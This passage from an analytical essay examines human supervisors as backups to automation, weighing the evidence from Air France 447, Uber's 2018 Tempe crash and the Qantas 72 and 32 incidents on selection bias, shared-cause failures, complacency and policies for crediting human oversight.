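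It also depends on what counts as success. All thirteen aircraft in the detailed sample stayed within their limits, and all the crews got their autopilot and autothrust back. One aircraft's speed readings were continuously wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than flight 447's were. But there was no sign that any crew had used the procedure that the safety case relied on. Applying the same formula to that result gives an upper bound of about 21% on the chance that a crew would use the procedure, with the same doubts about the sample.

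Some of the safe outcomes also involved luck. In two of the thirteen events, the autopilot came back on while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that an autopilot using such readings could move the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed. Nothing serious happened on those flights, so an analyst counting only crashes would record them as successes.

Watching ordinary flights would avoid the bias towards accidents, but French inspectors checked only about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year, and the BEA noted that crews know what inspectors expect and generally manage to behave accordingly. Recorded data from all flights are more promising, since pilots do not adjust their behaviour for a recorder in the same way. The data can show that an aircraft climbed 3,000 feet, but not whether the pilot understood why.

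The selection problem matters for anyone who cites the two accidents as proof that human oversight does not work, because that claim depends on how often operators fail. It matters less for Elish, who used both accidents to explain why operators absorb the blame for automated systems.

### Why Uber's operators have no failure rate

Calculating how often Uber's operators failed as a backup requires knowing how many times the software was heading for a collision and how many of those times the operator did not prevent it. The Tempe crash adds one to both numbers, but Uber's crash records contain little information about the other cases.

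The test car hit something in only two of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted. In one, it hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car.

That last case is probably a rescue. It appears in the records only because the parked car was in the way. If the space had been empty, the same good reaction would not have appeared in the list of crashes.

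Uber had a better, though incomplete, way to record when operators caught the software's mistakes. After an operator took over, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds. "Critical" was for a takeover in a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" was for a harmless one, usually because the software had done something odd. Counting the "Critical" marks would give a rough number of catches, but operators only had to press an icon if possible, and they could not know whether the software would have coped without them. To determine that, engineers would have had to replay each event in simulation.

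The misses are harder to count. If an operator was looking down while the software misjudged a pedestrian, and the pedestrian stepped back, nobody would have marked the event. Uber had both sensor recordings and video of the operator's eyes, so engineers could have searched the sensor recordings for such moments and compared them with the video.

Traffic records allow only a rough comparison between Uber's cars and ordinary drivers on the same road. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on Mill Avenue in 2018, and the stretch around the crash site had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years. At that level of traffic, drivers made about 61 million trips past the site in those ten years without a recorded pedestrian injury, while Uber's cars drove the route about 50,000 times and killed one pedestrian.

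Comparing Uber's crash with ordinary drivers' record on the same stretch of road is unfair, because the crash determined which stretch was examined. Uber tested on five routes around Tempe and in four other places, and the crash could have happened anywhere along them. Most short stretches of city road probably go ten years without a pedestrian injury, so almost any crash site would make ordinary drivers look nearly perfect. A fair comparison would cover every mile Uber's cars drove, but it would still measure the car and operator together.

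### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose the automation fails in a way that will cause an accident unless someone steps in. Call this event A, and call the person's failure to prevent the accident H. Then:

P(accident) = P(A) × P(H given A)

The second term is the chance that the person fails when the automation has failed. The person's ordinary error rate, measured in drills or on uneventful days, is a correct substitute only if the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely.

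The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Situation | Automation fails | Person then fails | Accidents per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1% | 1 |
| Shared cause | 1 in 10,000 trips | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| Poorer automation, alert supervisor | 1 in 1,000 trips | 2% | 20 |
| Better automation, complacent supervisor | 1 in 10,000 trips | 20% | 20 |

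The second row assumes that a tenth of the automation's failures have a cause that also confuses the person, who then misses half of them. The person still misses only 1% of the others:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

An unusual cause that accounts for only a tenth of the failures therefore makes accidents almost six times as likely. Averages from normal operation would not show this, because the cause is absent then.

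Flight 447 fits this pattern closely, because the blocked probes left the pilots to fly the aircraft manually and also corrupted some of the displays and warnings they needed to do so.

Complacency may weaken a human backup even when no common cause makes the software and the supervisor fail together. No such cause made Uber's software misjudge a pedestrian at the moment its operator looked down. A supervisor who trusts a reliable system may pay less attention on every trip, including the one on which the software fails. In the last two rows of the table, the automation becomes ten times as reliable and the supervisor ten times as likely to miss a failure, so the rate of missed failures stays the same.

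Nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out so neatly in a real car. Complacency can also undo only so much of the benefit of better automation. A supervisor who misses 2% of failures cannot get more than 50 times worse, so automation that becomes more than 50 times as reliable must reduce accidents even if the supervisor falls asleep. The danger is greatest when the system is reliable enough to make people complacent but still needs supervision. The NTSB noted that complacency is lower in simple tasks, so the effect will vary between jobs.

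The video from Tempe provides some evidence about the second term, but only for a single trip. The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If a failure had occurred at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that her eyes would have been off the road, although many of her glances were short enough to leave some time to react. Investigators studied that trip because it ended in a death, so the figure may be far too high for Uber's operators in general.

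The formula also shows why the French dispute over the severity of lost airspeed mattered. Certification guidance generally allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If a "major" failure occurred as often as allowed, crews could lose no more than one aircraft in 10,000 such events without exceeding the catastrophic limit, compared with one in 100 for a "hazardous" failure. These limits apply to equipment, not crew error, and a failure may be much rarer than the limit allows. But the known record of one loss in about 30 events is far worse than one in 10,000, and Airbus had no data that could have shown a rate that low.

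Additional safeguards need the same scrutiny as human backups. The A330's stall protection could have helped the struggling pilots, and Volvo's emergency braking could have helped the distracted operator, but both were off when these people had to act as the backup. Ice and the flight-control logic disabled the stall protection, while Uber deliberately disabled the emergency braking.

A second source of information may also depend on the first. The Aeroperu pilots no longer trusted their instruments and asked an air traffic controller for their altitude. The controller read it from a radar screen, and the pilots thought they had an independent check. But the figure came from the aircraft's own transmitter, so it was as wrong as the reading on their instruments.

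People can depend on each other in the same way. After flight 447 disappeared, the Brazilian controller expected his colleague in Dakar to call if the aircraft did not arrive. According to the BEA, the Dakar controller was waiting to hear from the controller in Sal, in Cape Verde. About six hours passed between the crew's last expected message and the first formal alert. The delay shows how each person in a chain may do less because the others are there, although it did not cause the crash.

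Dependence can also make a human backup more reliable than the ordinary error rate suggests, because an alarm may make a person much more attentive than usual. The Tempe operator, for example, responded quickly to the earlier disengagement alert. But the automation can only raise such an alarm if it detects its own failure.

### Two Qantas crews that coped

On 7 October 2008, eight months before flight 447, another A330 malfunctioned in cruise. Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending bursts of false readings. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the nose down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011).

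The command lasted less than two seconds. FlightGlobal reported that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and that a milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured. The crew quickly returned the aircraft to level flight, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

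This failure was much closer to something unforeseen, and no airline could have trained its pilots for it. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists the investigators' finding that Airbus had not fully considered frequent bursts of false data when it developed the software in the early 1990s. The same type of unit also malfunctioned this way on two other A330 flights, without upsetting the aircraft. Australian Aviation reported that this was the only known pitch-down of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and that investigators never established what triggered the fault.

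The crew had some advantages over the pilots of flight 447. The captain was at the controls, although the first officer had gone on a break and a second officer had taken his place. The ATSB found that the other two air-data units kept working correctly, so the pilots had good readings to compare with the bad ones. The right response to a sudden dive, bringing the nose back up, was also obvious and familiar. The captain's first pull on the stick had no effect, but the aircraft responded a moment later.

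The Qantas crew, also flying an A330, heard stall and overspeed warnings and rightly judged them false. The pilots of flight 447 heard a true stall warning and may have disbelieved it for similar reasons, with fatal results. A simple rule about obeying alarms would not have served both crews. They needed an independent way to tell whether the aircraft was really stalling.

The crew saved the aircraft, but no human could have reacted fast enough to prevent the first pitch-down. The passengers' best protection was a fastened seat belt. Airbus then redesigned how the computers process angle-of-attack data.

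The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more time. On 4 November 2010, a few minutes after the A380 took off from Singapore for Sydney, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. Pilots practise engine failures regularly, but no exercise had prepared this crew for so many simultaneous faults. They spent about 50 minutes working through the messages on the central warning screen, then calculated that they could stop on the runway with about 100 metres to spare. They landed back in Singapore nearly two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

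Five pilots were in the cockpit that day, because one captain was checking the crew and another was supervising him. The aircraft also stayed controllable, so some of them could fly it and check the essentials while others dealt with the messages. On flight 447, the pilot not flying had to choose between reading the messages and watching the climb, and the aircraft was stalling within a minute.

These two flights are as carefully selected as the accidents, since they are well known because the crews succeeded. They cannot show how often crews rescue an aircraft from an unforeseen failure, but they do show that crews can. Neither crew could have overlooked the failure, whereas the operator in Tempe could.

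### Support the person, add layers or stop counting

The same evidence supports at least three policies. One is to keep relying on people but prepare and inform them better. Most of the BEA's recommendations on training and cockpit displays follow this approach, and the earlier flights on which crews kept control give it some support. If trained people usually cope, it makes sense to find out what those who didn't cope lacked.

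The weakness of supporting human backups is that designers and trainers have to anticipate the failure. The BEA thought that the loss of airspeed readings could take too many forms for exhaustive training. General skills, such as flying by nose angle and thrust, carry over to more situations than rehearsed procedures do, but they fade without practice. Better information helps only a person who is looking, so a clearer display in Uber's car would have done little for an operator whose eyes were on the bottom of the console.

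A second policy is to add technical safeguards before relying on the person. The NTSB leaned this way when it argued that the risk of removing one layer of protection depends on what the remaining layers can do. Volvo's emergency braking best supports this view, because it would probably have helped in Tempe without any contribution from the operator, whose attention can fade by the seventy-fourth lap.

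Technical layers can cause accidents too. The pitch-down on Qantas 72 came partly from the automatic stall protection, the same function that flight 447 had lost. That isn't a good reason to remove the protection, which works properly on almost every flight. But engineers who add a technical layer have to account for its own failures and check that it doesn't depend on the same sensors as the system it backs up.

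The most radical policy is to stop counting human supervision as a safeguard. A person could still watch and intervene, but the designer would have to show that the system was safe enough without them. Bainbridge came close to this position for failures that unfold within seconds. Marc Green's view that nobody could have stayed focused on Uber's route also supports it. Tempe was not an isolated case, since the NTSB also found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. However, these crashes too came to light because they ended badly.

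Applying this rule everywhere would give up real protection. It would give no credit to the crew of Qantas 32 and would rule out many aircraft whose safety depends on a competent pilot. It might also reduce safety if a company that no longer counted on its supervisors stopped training or checking on them.

A moderate version would let designers count on a supervisor only as far as they had measured the supervisor's performance in realistic conditions, including surprises and long uneventful shifts. Before the accident, Air France could have searched its flight data for crews' responses to lost airspeed readings, as it did afterwards. Uber could have reviewed a random sample of its videos to find out how often its operators were watching the road. Under this version, Uber could not have counted on its operators at all in March 2018, because it had not measured how well they did the job.
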